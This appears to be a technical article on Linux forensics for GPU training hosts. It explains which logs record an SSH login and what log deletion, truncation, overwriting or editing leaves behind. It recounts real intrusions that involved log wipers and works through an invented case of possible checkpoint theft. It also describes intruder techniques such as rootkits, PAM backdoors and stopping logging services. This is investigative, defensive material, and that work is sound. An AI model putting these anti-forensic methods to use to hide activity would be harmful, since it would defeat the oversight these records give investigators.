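# Forensic traces on Linux servers that survive cleared logs

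## How a GPU training host records activity, and what clearing its logs removes

Linux forensics is the branch of computer security that reconstructs past events on a Linux machine from the records and leftover data on its disks and in its memory. Linux servers write many such records by default, including logins, program errors, hardware faults, and services starting and stopping. Administrators mostly use them to find faults. After a break-in they become evidence, but an intruder with access to root, the account with unlimited rights over the machine, can delete them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists several examples, including TeamTNT, which removed the general system log, and Rocke, which cleared files across the log directory. Evidence often survives such deletion because several programs record the same event separately,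 and deleting a file does not by itself erase the disk blocks that held it.

A GPU training host is one Linux server (or "node") in a cluster that trains AI models on graphics processors. People and automated accounts reach it over SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for encrypted remote login. They rarely start training runs by hand. A scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, assigns jobs to hosts and starts them, usually inside containers. A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel, the core of the operating system, gives its own view of files, processes and network. Local disks hold scratch data. The host also mounts directories from shared storage so that they look local. Some of these directories contain checkpoints, the files in which a training program periodically saves the model's weights (its learned numbers).

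Anyone who copies a checkpoint has the model. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so comparing the file with a backup can't show whether someone copied it. The file's last-access time is also weak evidence, because Linux updates access times only intermittently, as Pomeranz notes in *Linux Forensics*. An investigator has to work from the activity around the file: which account logged in and from where, what processes it started, which directories they could read, and how long they ran.

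### The path of one SSH login

When an account logs in with an SSH key, the kernel accepts the network connection and hands it to sshd, the SSH server program, normally without logging anything. The kernel's message buffer holds mostly hardware and driver messages, plus firewall messages if an administrator has written a rule that logs new connections.

sshd checks the key and composes a line of text with the account name, the source address and port, and the key's fingerprint. It does not write this line to a file. It sends it to the system's logging socket with two labels from syslog, the Unix logging standard that dates from the early 1980s. The facility label gives the type of program, and the severity label runs from 0 (emergency) to 7 (debug). A syslog message carries both as one number, which Nikkel (2021), in *Practical Linux Forensics*, defines as eight times the facility plus the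 severity. sshd normally uses facility 4 (auth) and severity 6 (informational), so its line carries the number 38.

PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules) handles most of the steps in opening the session. It is a set of libraries that sit between programs such as sshd and the methods of checking an account. One PAM module logs that the session has opened under facility 10 (authpriv), which makes the message's number 86. Another gives the kernel the account's user number. The kernel attaches this number to the session as the login UID and keeps it when the user becomes root, so an action by root can later be traced to the account that logged in.

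sshd and PAM send their messages to systemd-journald, the logging service of systemd, which starts and supervises the host's other services. journald adds fields that the sender cannot set, including the process ID and user ID, and stores the result in the systemd journal, either on disk or only in memory, depending on its configuration. On Ubuntu, it also passes each message to rsyslog, the service that writes the text logs. rsyslog compares the message's labels with its rules and appends a line to every matching file. Messages labeled auth or authpriv go to auth.log, usually without the labels themselves.

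An rsyslog rule can also send messages to another machine. For an investigator, this rule may be the most valuable line in the configuration, because an intruder with root on one host does not automatically control a separate log server. Nikkel suggests comparing the two copies, because a mismatch may expose tampering. A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, since the traditional network transport for syslog does not detect lost packets. A third party can also forge messages in transit.

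The kernel's audit subsystem is a second logging path, independent of syslog. It records security events and, where an administrator has set rules for them, individual system calls. These are a program's requests to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. sshd and PAM also report logins to the audit subsystem. The auditd service saves these records, each with the login UID, in audit.log. Ubuntu does not install auditd by default, so many hosts never had that file. journald can also collect audit messages, which occasionally leaves a second copy.

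sshd then updates the login databases. These are utmp for current sessions, wtmp for the history of logins and logouts, and lastlog for each account's most recent login. Failed attempts go to btmp. Finally sshd starts the account's shell, usually bash, the program that reads typed commands. Bash holds the commands in memory and normally writes them to a history file when the session ends. If the user becomes root along the way, PAM logs another session, and the root shell has a history file of its own.

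On a host with auditd, this login has produced entries in the systemd journal, auth.log, audit.log, utmp, wtmp, lastlog and the shell history. Programs can also bypass these and write their own log files, as container runtimes and schedulers often do. Nikkel (2023), in *Forensic Artifacts in Modern Linux Systems*, counts such files as a third destination, alongside syslog and the systemd journal.

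| Store | Usual path | Writer | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel message buffer | Memory only; the command dmesg prints it | Kernel | Text messages |
| Systemd journal | /var/log/journal/ followed by the machine's ID; /run/log/journal/ if held in memory | systemd-journald | Binary database |
| Authentication log | /var/log/auth.log (Ubuntu, Debian); /var/log/secure (Red Hat) | rsyslog | Plain text |
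| General log | /var/log/syslog (Ubuntu, Debian); /var/log/messages (Red Hat) | rsyslog | Plain text |
| Kernel log | /var/log/kern.log | rsyslog | Plain text |
| Audit records | /var/log/audit/audit.log | auditd | Text made of named fields |
| Current sessions | /run/utmp | sshd and other login programs | Binary, fixed-length entries |
| Login history | /var/log/wtmp | sshd and other login programs | Binary, fixed-length entries |
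| Failed logins | /var/log/btmp | sshd and other login programs | Binary, fixed-length entries |
| Latest login per account | /var/log/lastlog | sshd and other login programs | Binary, one slot per user number |
| Shell history | .bash_history in each home directory | bash | Plain text |
| Container state | /var/lib/docker/ or /var/lib/containerd/ | Container runtime | Configuration files, databases and the containers' own files |
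| Job logs | Varies by site; often /var/log/slurm/ or /var/log/pods/ | Slurm's host service, or the container runtime under Kubernetes | Plain text |

Everything under /run is in memory and disappears at shutdown. The rest normally survives a restart, though not the automatic reimaging that some clusters apply to faulty hosts.

### Inodes, extents and the four kinds of clearing

What a deletion leaves behind depends on how the file system stores a file. A disk offers only numbered blocks, and a file system such as ext4 or XFS organises them. For each file it keeps an inode, a record of the owner, size, times and block locations. The name is not in the inode. It sits in a directory, whose entries pair names with inode numbers. The locations take the form of extents, or runs of consecutive blocks, so that "120 blocks starting at block 88,000" can describe a whole log file. A crash halfway through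 a change could leave these structures in contradiction, so ext4 and XFS first write the change to a reserved area, the file-system journal, and replay it after a crash. This area is circular: new changes overwrite the oldest. With the usual settings it holds changes to the structures and not the contents of files. An old copy of an inode may therefore survive there for a while, but the text of a log normally will not. (The systemd journal is unrelated, despite the name.)

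Deleting a file removes its name. The file system frees the inode and its blocks once no other name and no running program refers to the inode. The text stays in those blocks until new data replaces it or the drive erases it after a discard command. Pomeranz notes that finding it is harder than on Windows because Linux file systems zero important metadata at deletion. If a program still has the file open, the blocks stay allocated, and an investigator can copy the contents out through /proc, the directory where the kernel presents running processes as files. Pomeranz demonstrates this by deleting a running copy of bash and recovering it through /proc with an identical checksum. An investigator can recover a deleted log file the same way as long as rsyslog still has it open.

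Truncating a log cuts its length to zero but keeps its name and inode. The file system frees the old blocks at once, even if a process has the file open, though the old text may remain in them, as after a deletion. The logging service keeps writing to the same file, so a few hours later the log looks normal except that it starts too late. The truncation happened no later than the first entry, assuming the clock was right and nobody edited the file afterwards.

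Overwriting a log file replaces the data in the blocks it occupies, and for practical purposes the old data is gone. But it affects only the blocks that belong to the file at that moment. Earlier copies can remain elsewhere on the disk, because most systems rotate their logs, using a program such as logrotate to periodically rename, compress and eventually delete old ones. Records of the same events in other stores also remain.

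An intruder who edits a log selectively removes chosen entries and leaves the rest. *Have Your Cake and Eat it Too?* (Potaczek, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2022) describes WIPERIGHT, a tool that removes one user's entries from lastlog, utmp, wtmp and the process-accounting log. The edited file can look intact, so this is the hardest kind of clearing to notice from the file alone. Investigators find it through contradictions, such as a login that appears in the systemd journal but not in wtmp, or a gap in the sequence numbers that some stores add to their records. If the tool writes a shortened copy and renames it over the original, the original text may still lie in free space, as after a deletion, whereas editing in place overwrites the entries.

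A log can also have gaps for reasons other than these four. Routine log rotation deletes old files on schedule. An intruder may also stop the logging service before doing anything else, so the entries are never written and can't be recovered. Some syslog services write a mark at regular intervals, which helps distinguish a quiet hour from an hour without logging.

### Intrusions that investigators reconstructed after log cleaning

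In May 2020, operators of academic supercomputers across Europe discovered that intruders were moving from one site to the next. Like GPU clusters, these machines are shared Linux hosts with SSH access, a scheduler, and users who have accounts at several sites. bwHPC's *IT security incident*, a notice from the computing network of Baden-Württemberg, listed five systems as unavailable. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) analysed two programs from the attacks. One gave its user a root shell, and the other, named "low", removed the intruders' traces from several log files.

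*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) shows how the cleaning affected the response at the University of Bath. Davenport led the university's incident team and reproduces its timeline. On the evening of 12 May, the administrator of Balena, a 3,000-core machine, saw no sign that anyone had gained root, but by the next afternoon he believed that the intruders had compromised it. That night the operators of a larger system circulated the names and checksums of two files, .fonts and .low, and described .low as probably a toolkit for manipulating logs. The checksum for .low appears among the eight cleaner samples that Cado Security lists. The checksum for .fonts matches none of Cado's samples, which fits one researcher's observation that the attackers compiled their tools afresh on victims' machines. For anyone searching a cluster, an oddly named file with root privileges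 was a better clue than a checksum.

Investigators still established that the intruders used stolen SSH credentials and came in from three networks in Poland and China, and Bath put its own exposure at 3 to 15 May. So some record of the logins had survived the log cleaner, though neither Cado Security nor Davenport identifies it. *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (Buchmüller, 2020) dates the wider series of break-ins earlier, from November 2019 to March 2020. It reports that staff found two exploit programs on two systems, and that the attackers read sshd's logs and users' shell histories to pick their next targets.

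The question most relevant to stolen weights, whether the intruders had taken anything, stayed open. On 19 May Davenport told the university that there was no evidence "either way", and six years later he still did not know which root exploit they had used at Bath. The University of Edinburgh, whose ARCHER machine also went offline, said it had found no evidence of any effect on research, client or personal data, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). When intruders carry a log cleaner, a lack of evidence is a weaker sign that nothing was taken than it would be on a host with intact logs, so Edinburgh's statement may be less reassuring than it sounds. The motive is also disputed. A European incident team reported cryptocurrency mining, Edinburgh denied it for ARCHER, and Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage.

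A series of bank intrusions in Indonesia shows much more clearly which traces survived. Group-IB, a security company that investigated them, reports in *UNC2891* (2025) that the attackers had two log wipers, each able to empty whole logs or remove entries that matched set criteria. At one bank in 2022, the company found more than 30 compromised systems. One server's bash history still contained the commands that ran a wiper. The attackers had also replaced a PAM module with a backdoor that recorded every login passing through it, including the time, account and source, in an encrypted file. This file served as a substitute login database and dated the earliest known activity to November 2017. Potaczek and colleagues, who investigated the same group mostly on Solaris, another Unix system, decoded files of this kind and traced the attackers from machine to machine.

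The group returned to the same bank in 2024 through a Raspberry Pi, a pocket-sized computer, attached to a network switch. This time the hosts had been forwarding command records to a central database, and the wiper could not reach those copies. From these records, Group-IB could date a login from another internal host to 22:40:28 on 6 June, a file transfer to the same second, and the start of the disguised toolkit to 22:41:34. The database also held the commands that ran the wiper. A hidden backdoor was harder to trace because the attackers had mounted another directory over its entry in /proc. The usual commands showed network connections with no program attached, and only a copy of the host's memory revealed the two processes responsible.

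I would not read these cases as proof that cleaning fails in general, since nobody publishes a reconstruction that found nothing.

Group-IB could not establish how the attackers first got in at the 2022 bank or at a second bank in 2023, where the earliest evidence was four years old and old logs were missing. ESET (2021) examined Kobalos, a supercomputer backdoor that may be unrelated to the 2020 break-ins, and found no command history from the attack on any infected machine. The operators had also forged the timestamps of the files they replaced. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (2026) describes a May 2026 case from Group-IB's research in which cryptocurrency miners stopped the core logging services, tampered with authentication logs and ran a program that deleted its own file. Very little remained on disk, and Group-IB recommended memory analysis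 and real-time forwarding of logs.

### An invented case: host g17

The following case is invented. It supplies the worked examples in later sections, and its facts stay fixed.

Host g17 is an x86-64 machine in a GPU training cluster. It runs Ubuntu 24.04 and has an ext4 root disk and an XFS scratch disk. All times are UTC on 3 March 2026.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The account svc-train (UID 1042) logs in by SSH from another cluster host |
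| 02:12 | The session becomes root |
| 02:14 | It starts a container with a checkpoint directory mounted |
| 02:41 | It removes the container |
| 02:47 | The intruder deletes the text logs and one systemd journal file covering 01:50 to 02:47, and truncates wtmp and audit.log |
| 09:30 | Investigators arrive |

The host ran for 6 hours and 43 minutes between the clearing and the investigators' arrival, and any write in that time could have reused a freed block. The wtmp and audit.log files still have their names and inodes, but the text logs and the missing journal file no longer have names.

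The container existed for 27 minutes, long enough to move about 2 terabytes over a fully used link of 10 gigabits per second. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each is roughly that size, so a very large model could have been copied in full, but the timing alone does not show that any data left the host.

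## Securing the evidence before the host is rebooted or reimaged

When the investigators reach g17 at 09:30, the host is still running, and some of the evidence may exist only in its memory. They can collect selected files and command output while it runs, copy its entire memory, or cut the power and work from the disks, but each method loses some evidence that another would keep.

Live collection is the quickest method. Pomeranz demonstrates it with UAC (Unix-like Artifacts Collector), a free script that runs a long list of commands on the host, copies important files and packs everything into one archive. On a small virtual machine in July 2022, UAC took 518 seconds and produced about 20 MB. Nearly three minutes of that was spent listing the metadata of every file, so a GPU host would probably take longer, because a scratch disk can hold millions of files. Pomeranz recommends live collection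 for investigations that span hundreds of machines, because it works over slow links and does not interrupt jobs. But it changes the host slightly, relies on commands that an intruder may have tampered with, and leaves out free disk space, which may still contain the text of deleted logs.

A full memory capture includes running programs, network connections, encryption keys and parts of files that the kernel has cached. It can also expose programs that the host's own commands do not show. However, the capture can take hours on a host with 2 TB of memory, and the kernel may block access.

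Pulling the power stops all writes at once, which protects the freed blocks and gives the intruder's programs no chance to react. A clean shutdown gives up both advantages, because services write final messages and close their files. However, a power cut loses everything in memory, possibly including the keys to encrypted disks. It also loses the most recent file changes, usually from about the last 30 seconds, which Linux had not yet written to disk. Those seconds hardly matter on g17, where the logs were cleared almost seven hours earlier.

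g17 has an ordinary disk installation, so the investigators can use all three methods in turn:

1. Isolate the host without restarting it, and suspend automatic repair straight away. Otherwise the intruder may keep access, or the cluster's own software may restart the machine.
2. Suspend log rotation, scheduled discard and container clean-up, which delete data or let the drive erase it.
3. Copy deleted files that programs still have open, record the live state, and copy the directories that exist only in memory. This takes minutes, and a single service restart could destroy part of it.
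4. Capture the memory.
5. Cut the power and image the disks, which means copying every block, including the free ones.

Many procedures put memory capture first, because every command run on the host changes its memory slightly. If the host has 2 TB of memory, that order would delay the collection of small, fragile items by an hour or more.

### Keeping the cluster from repairing the host

Investigators can isolate g17 without changing its configuration by setting rules on a network switch or firewall so that only their own workstation can reach it. They should first note which shared directories the host has mounted, since commands that access them may hang once the storage is unreachable.

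Cluster management software may automatically restart a host that stops reporting its status. Azure's managed Kubernetes service treats a host as unhealthy after 10 minutes without a status report and reboots it if it stays unhealthy for at least five more. An investigator who cuts a host off from the network may therefore have only about 15 minutes before it restarts. If the reboot does not help, the service reimages the host, replacing the installed system with a fresh copy, and then redeploys it. Redeploying moves a virtual machine to other hardware and loses its temporary disks, according to an older Microsoft page, *Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) node auto-repair*. Microsoft lists network configuration errors among the cases that may prevent a repair, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

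Default settings for automatic repair differ between operators. HyperPod, Amazon's service for training clusters, reboots or replaces faulty hosts unless an administrator sets recovery to "None", according to AWS's *Automatic node recovery and auto-resume*. Together AI, a GPU cloud operator, lists a "quick reprovision" as the response to an unavailable Slurm host, which waits for the customer's approval unless the customer has made repair fully automatic. NVSentinel, a repair system NVIDIA publishes for Kubernetes, only monitors hosts by default, though NVIDIA's internal deployments run it with full repair, according to NVIDIA's *NVSentinel Overview*. The system labels each host with its current repair state, as NVIDIA's *Runbook* shows, so an investigator can check whether a repair is already under way.

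Some commands for taking a host out of service can destroy evidence. Kubernetes administrators can cordon a host, which keeps new work off it, or drain it, which also evicts running containers and may destroy their files. Draining a Slurm host instead lets running jobs finish. On HyperPod, however, changing a Slurm host's state to "fail" is part of requesting a reboot, according to AWS's *Manually replace or reboot a node*, so someone who marks a suspect host as failed just to keep jobs off it could restart it.

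On g17 itself, the investigators stop the timers that start log rotation and discard, and suspend the routines that remove finished containers. Stopping the timers until the next restart is enough, and it avoids writing configuration changes to disk, as disabling them would. Ubuntu normally runs discard early on Mondays, and 3 March 2026 is a Tuesday, so the next run is probably six days away unless an administrator has turned on continuous discard.

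### Deleted logs that a program still has open

The kernel does not free a deleted file while a program has it open, so a log that the intruder deleted hours ago can survive if the logging service has run without interruption since then.

For each running process, `/proc/<pid>/fd` contains a numbered link to every file the process has open. If a file has been deleted, its link shows the old path followed by "(deleted)". An investigator can list these links with `ls -l /proc/[0-9]*/fd` and copy a deleted file by reading its link, which opens the inode directly. This works even though the logging service opened the file only for writing.

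rsyslog is the most promising place to look. It keeps the text logs open and goes on appending to them after deletion. If it has run without a restart since before 02:47, the deleted auth.log on g17 still contains the 02:10 login, along with everything that rsyslog has added since. There is a quick way to guess. rsyslog creates a new auth.log only when it reopens its files, so if /var/log has no auth.log at 09:30, the old one is probably still open. A new auth.log that starts after 02:47 suggests that rsyslog has let go of the old one.

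Other services on g17 are less likely to have a recoverable log open. auditd keeps audit.log open, but the intruder truncated that file, which freed its blocks immediately. systemd-journald starts a new file when it finds that its current one has been deleted, so it has probably closed the deleted journal file by now. Programs open wtmp only briefly to add an entry. On other hosts, container runtimes, Slurm's host service and log-forwarding agents may have deleted logs open.

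Restarting rsyslog would release the file, and log rotation could too, because it normally ends by telling rsyslog to reopen its logs. The investigators should therefore copy the file before they touch the service. They should send the copy to another machine, because writing it to g17's root disk could overwrite the freed blocks of a different log.

A deleted file that was still open survives a sudden power cut. Its inode stays on the disk in a list of unfinished deletions, which ext4 and XFS complete the next time someone mounts the disk normally. A clean shutdown usually completes the deletion, because the service closes the file and the kernel then frees it.

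Investigators can recover deleted programs in the same way, through the exe link in the process's directory. UAC lists these links for all processes. In data from a honeypot (a machine set up to attract attackers), Pomeranz finds two processes, lsof and xterm, running from deleted files in a hidden directory under /dev/shm. The fake lsof was listening for network connections on port 1337, which the real program does not need to do.

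### Copying what exists only in memory

Any account can write to /dev/shm, and the directory exists only in memory, which makes it a convenient place to hide tools. /run is also in memory. Pomeranz has seen little attacker activity there, but it contains utmp and, on some hosts, the only systemd journal. The investigators list both directories with their timestamps and then copy them to another machine. They also save the kernel message buffer and, on a GPU host, the error records for the GPUs and the links between them. AWS's *Troubleshooting Guide* recommends collecting these before a reboot because they do not survive it.

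In Pomeranz's example, UAC writes its results to /root. On g17 that directory is on the root disk, so writing there could overwrite freed blocks. A memory-backed directory or a remote disk is safer.

Capturing memory is harder on modern hosts than it used to be. LiME, long a standard tool, is a kernel module that someone must compile for the host's exact kernel. AVML, a free Microsoft program, needs no compilation on the host and reads memory through special files such as /proc/kcore. Both fail on many machines that use Secure Boot, a firmware feature that permits only signed software to start. With Secure Boot on, Ubuntu's kernel also enters a restricted mode called lockdown, in which even root cannot load an unsigned module. AVML cannot capture memory under lockdown, according to Docs.rs' *avml 0.18.0*. Adding a signing key for LiME would require a restart, which would wipe the memory.

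*LEMON* (Oliveri, Cavenati and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that avoids the problem. It uses eBPF, a kernel facility that runs small programs after an automatic safety check and does not require them to be signed. The tool loads an eBPF program that copies memory in blocks of 2 MB, and an ordinary program then writes the blocks to a file or sends them over the network. It worked in a test on a physical machine running Ubuntu 24.04 with Secure Boot and lockdown, a setup close to what g17 may have. A stricter form of lockdown would block it as well, but no major distribution enables that form by default.

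In the same tests, LiME, AVML and LEMON all worked about as fast as the destination could accept data, which was 4 gigabits per second for the disk and, for the two tools that can send data directly, 1 gigabit per second for the network. The test machine had only 32 GB of memory. A host with 2 TB has 16 trillion bits to copy:

| Destination | Speed | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Disk in the tests | 4 gigabits per second | 4,000 seconds, or 1 hour 7 minutes |
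| Network in the tests | 1 gigabit per second | 16,000 seconds, or 4 hours 27 minutes |
| Faster network, if the tool and the receiver keep up | 10 gigabits per second | 1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes |

The host keeps running while its memory is copied, so the result mixes contents from different moments. To measure this, Oliveri and colleagues froze a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory, saved an exact reference copy, and compared it with what each tool captured. On a nearly idle system, captures to disk differed from the reference by about 230 MB, or 2.7% of memory, and captures over the network by less than 10 MB. Both figures were roughly ten times higher on a desktop with a browser open. They conclude that capturing over the network is better, even though it is slower. On a busy host with 2 TB of memory, however, the changes during several hours of copying could outweigh the benefit.

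A stronger reason to use the network on g17 is that saving a memory image to a local disk would overwrite a huge number of freed blocks, perhaps including those of the deleted logs. AVML is designed to write to a file, and Pomeranz gets around this with a FIFO, which looks like a file but passes whatever one program writes to it directly to another program, which then sends the data to a remote machine. A FIFO takes up an inode but no data blocks. His example puts it in /tmp, where it could reuse the inode of a deleted log, so /dev/shm is a better choice. Newer versions of AVML may not need the FIFO. LinuxLinks lists direct streaming to remote storage as a feature, but Oliveri and colleagues report that the version they tested saved the image to disk before uploading it.

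A memory image is hard to read without a description of the kernel's data structures. Volatility, the most widely used analysis program, needs one that matches the exact kernel version, and Pomeranz warns that a matching one can be impossible to obtain later. Many current kernels provide most of the necessary information in /sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux and /proc/kallsyms, which take seconds to copy. Oliveri and colleagues used these two files to build a working description for an Android phone.

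LEMON copies only the host's main memory, so any weights or other data on the GPUs themselves will be missing from the image.

### Imaging the disks and mounting the copies

After saving the memory, the investigators cut the power to g17 and read its disks from another machine. Pomeranz suggests dc3dd for a plain copy or ewfacquire for a compressed one. The investigators record a checksum of each image and include any swap space, where Linux puts memory contents that do not fit in RAM. If a disk is encrypted and nobody has the key, they must copy the unlocked volume before cutting the power. A copy from a running host has the same weakness as a live memory capture because the disk changes while the tool reads it.

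Mounting a copy to look at its files can also alter the evidence. After a power cut, ext4 and XFS normally replay the file-system journal at the next mount, writing newer inodes and directory blocks over older ones. They also finish any interrupted deletions. If rsyslog still had the deleted auth.log open when the power was cut, a normal mount would free the inode that the investigators want.

Mounting a file system read-only does not prevent journal recovery from writing to it. When Pomeranz mounts an ext4 image with the option `ro`, the kernel reports that it will enable write access for the recovery. The recovery fails only because he has also made the underlying device read-only. In an earlier check, the same file system had appeared to be properly unmounted, so that check isn't reliable either.

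The mount option `noload` skips the journal replay on ext4, and `norecovery` skips it on XFS. Investigators combine either one with `ro`, and with `noexec`, which stops them from accidentally running a program from the image. They should also make the underlying device read-only. Without the replay, some files or directories may look outdated or damaged because part of their latest state is still in the journal. Investigators can let the replay happen on a second copy of the image and compare the results, leaving the first copy unchanged.

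### Finding what a rootkit hid from live commands

Investigators can also use an offline copy to check the output of the live commands, which may be wrong if the host has a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence. Pomeranz describes two common designs for Linux. A library rootkit inserts its own code between ordinary programs and the system's standard functions, so that commands such as ls and ps leave out certain files and processes. Programs with all their libraries built in, such as AVML, are immune to it, but UAC depends largely on the host's own commands. A kernel rootkit changes the kernel's system calls, so it can give false results to every program on the host.

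Pomeranz's example is Diamorphine, a kernel rootkit that replaces the system calls for listing directories. This hides files, and also processes, because ps finds processes by listing /proc. Volatility doesn't need those calls because it reads the kernel's data structures directly from a memory image. The kernel tracks its modules in more than one place, and Volatility compares the lists. In Pomeranz's test, this comparison exposed Diamorphine but also flagged a harmless module, so a mismatch is a reason to look closer but isn't proof of a rootkit.

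Investigators can make a similar comparison for files with a disk image. They use a clean machine to list every file in the image, then compare that list with the one UAC made on the live host. If a file appears only in the list from the image, a rootkit probably hid it, unless a program created the file after UAC made its list or UAC was set to skip the file's directory.

Some rootkits could escape both checks. A rootkit that exists only in memory leaves nothing in the disk image. All three capture tools rely on the running kernel, so a sufficiently capable kernel rootkit could give them false data. If the host is a virtual machine, its operator can avoid relying on that kernel by pausing the machine and copying its memory from outside.

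### Hosts whose system disappears at restart

The plan for g17 includes a power cut because its system is on a disk. On many clusters, that step would destroy most of the evidence. Warewulf, an open-source cluster manager, does not install anything on its hosts. Each time a host starts, its firmware obtains a network address and downloads a small boot program, which then fetches the kernel and a complete system image from a central server. By default, this image runs entirely in memory, according to Warewulf's *Introduction*. The design appeals to administrators because every reboot makes a host "exactly the same as its neighbors" (Warewulf, *Cluster Provisioning*).

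On such a host, /var/log is in memory too, unless an administrator has moved it. Deleting a log frees memory instead of disk blocks, and the kernel may reuse that memory within seconds. An investigator can still copy the deleted file through /proc if a service has it open. Otherwise, the best remaining sources are a memory capture and any logs the host had already sent to a log server. The host may also have a local disk worth imaging, since GSI's *Warewulf 4.x HPC Provisioning* notes that such hosts can use one for temporary files.

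Warewulf can also run a program on the host that periodically refreshes certain configuration files. If the intruder altered one of these files, the next refresh could restore the original and remove the evidence, so investigators should stop the program early.

NVIDIA's Base Command Manager keeps a master copy of the system on a central server and sets up each host from it at boot, as NVIDIA's *Introduction* explains. It can also synchronise a running host with the master copy without a restart. Local changes survive only if an administrator has put the files on exclude lists. In an example from NVIDIA's *NVSM Multinode Provisioning (BCM DGX SuperPOD)*, even NVIDIA's own configuration files need such an entry to survive a reboot. Investigators should find out whether the lists cover /var/log, and ask the administrators to lock the master copy, which prevents hosts from using it until someone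 unlocks it. Even then, removing the disks is safer than starting the host on its usual network. Softpanorama's *Working with images* reproduces an older manual for the software's predecessor, in which the default setting checks a host's partitions at boot and recreates them if it finds errors.

Other hosts start from a read-only system image and write all changes to a separate layer, which may also be in memory. The command `findmnt /` shows the type of the root file system. "ext4" or "xfs" normally means that the system is on a disk, while "tmpfs" or "rootfs" means that it is in memory. If the type is "overlay", investigators still have to find where the changes are stored. If that layer is in memory, they need to copy all of it and check the copy before anyone turns off the power.

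## Reading the systemd journal and testing it for tampering

journald and rsyslog keep separate files, so an intruder who deletes the text logs leaves the systemd journal intact. On g17 the intruder went further and deleted one journal file, covering 01:50 to 02:47, which is the whole of the intrusion. The remaining journal files show roughly how many entries disappeared with it, and some of them may contain messages from the same hour.

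### Where the systemd journal is and how far back it goes

The Storage setting determines whether the systemd journal survives a restart. The manual page *journald.conf(5)* lists four values. With "persistent", journald writes to /var/log/journal on disk, and uses memory only during early boot or when it cannot write to the disk. With "volatile", it writes only to /run/log/journal, which is in memory. With "auto", it writes to disk if /var/log/journal exists and to memory if it doesn't. With "none", it keeps nothing, although it can still forward messages to rsyslog.

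For years "auto" was the default, so distributions decided whether the journal was kept on disk by creating the directory or leaving it out. Debian (2020) announced that its systemd package would create the directory on new installations and upgrades, starting with version 244.1-2. Ubuntu creates it too, so a host like g17 normally has its journal on disk. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 and 9 normally leave it out, so a reboot erases the whole journal. In version 259, systemd made "persistent" the default. The Debian announcement also raised the possibility of no longer installing rsyslog by default. Debian 12 made that change, so on many newer Debian servers the systemd journal is the only general log.

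Investigators should read journald's settings from the disk image, because an administrator or an intruder may have changed them. Override files in several directories can change the settings in the main file, /etc/systemd/journald.conf, and when they conflict, the one whose name sorts last takes precedence. If someone switched Storage to "volatile", journald left the existing files on the disk and wrote later entries to memory. A service can also have its own journal namespace, a separate set of files that journalctl, the program for reading the journal, does not show unless the investigator asks for it.

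Size limits determine how far back the entries go. By default the journal can use up to 10% of its file system and must leave 15% free, with each figure capped at 4 GB. A root disk of 40 GB or more allows 4 GB of journal files. journald starts a new file when the current one reaches its maximum size, normally 128 MB on such a disk, or after a month. It deletes the oldest archived files once the total exceeds the limit. 4 GB holds about 40 days of entries at 100 MB a day, or two days at 2 GB a day. On a shared host, a limit of 100 files may apply sooner because every user's files count towards it.

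A single service that logs heavily can push older evidence out of the journal early. journald slows this by dropping messages from any service that sends more than 10,000 in 30 seconds, and it records how many it dropped. The limit rises up to sixfold with free disk space.

### How a journal file stores an entry

Systemd's *Journal File Format* describes a journal file as a header followed by a series of objects. The header contains the machine's ID, the first and last sequence numbers in the file and the times of the first and last entries. `journalctl --header` prints this header. Each object begins with 16 bytes that contain a type number, a byte of flags, six empty bytes and the object's size.

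| Object | Type number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 | One field name with one value, such as _UID=0, and a count of the entries that use it |
| Field | 2 | One field name, linked to the values that occur with it |
| Entry | 3 | A sequence number, two timestamps, a boot ID and links to the entry's data objects |
| Hash tables | 4 and 5 | Indexes for finding data objects and field objects by content |
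| Entry array | 6 | A list of entries in order |
| Tag | 7 | A cryptographic seal over the objects before it |

When sshd reports a login, journald turns the message into a set of fields, usually fewer than 30, and looks up each field in the data hash table. If the file already has a data object for `_EXE=/usr/sbin/sshd`, journald reuses it; otherwise it appends a new one. It then appends an entry object that links to these data objects. Finally, it adds the entry to the file's list of all entries and to each data object's own list. These lists let journalctl find every entry with `_UID=0` without reading the rest of the file.

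A journal file stores each value once, so a host that logs a million lines from sshd may have only a few dozen copies of the program's path on disk, roughly one per journal file. This storage method also means that nobody can cut a single entry out of the file with a text editor. journald only appends entries and has no command to remove one, so anyone who wants to remove an entry has to delete the whole file, damage it or rebuild it with special software.

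Every entry records the wall-clock time at which journald received the message and a monotonic time, which counts up from the last boot and is unaffected by setting the clock. Within one boot, both should advance by the same amount, apart from small clock corrections. On g17, the last entry before the missing file and the first entry after it should be about 57 minutes, or 3,420 seconds, apart on both clocks. If the wall clock shows 57 minutes and the monotonic clock shows 20, someone or something changed the wall clock in between.

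### Fields that the sender cannot set

A program can attach almost any field to its message, and journald does not check the values. Any process can therefore send a line with the identifier "sshd" and the text of a successful login. journald itself adds the fields whose names begin with an underscore, and the sender can't alter them. The manual page *systemd.journal-fields(7)* calls these trusted fields.

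Three of them are especially useful on g17. _UID contains the user number of the sending process, _EXE contains the path of its program, and _AUDIT_LOGINUID contains the login UID. An entry with _UID=0 and _AUDIT_LOGINUID=1042 came from a process that ran as root in a session opened by svc-train. This command finds all such entries in a copied directory:

`journalctl --directory=/evidence/journal _UID=0 _AUDIT_LOGINUID=1042`

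If a line looks like an sshd login message but its _EXE field contains another path, a different program wrote it. The _TRANSPORT field shows how a message arrived, for instance from the kernel, over the syslog socket, or from the audit subsystem if journald collects audit records. Debian leaves this collection off by default (Boccassi, *NEWS*).

Trusted fields can be wrong or incomplete. If a service starts other programs that write to its standard output, their lines may carry the parent's process and user IDs. A process can also change its own name and command line, which journald copies into _COMM and _CMDLINE, so _EXE is more reliable. Some fields may be missing if the process exits before journald looks it up. "Trusted" only means that journald added the value, so an intruder with root can still forge it by replacing journald or writing to its files directly.

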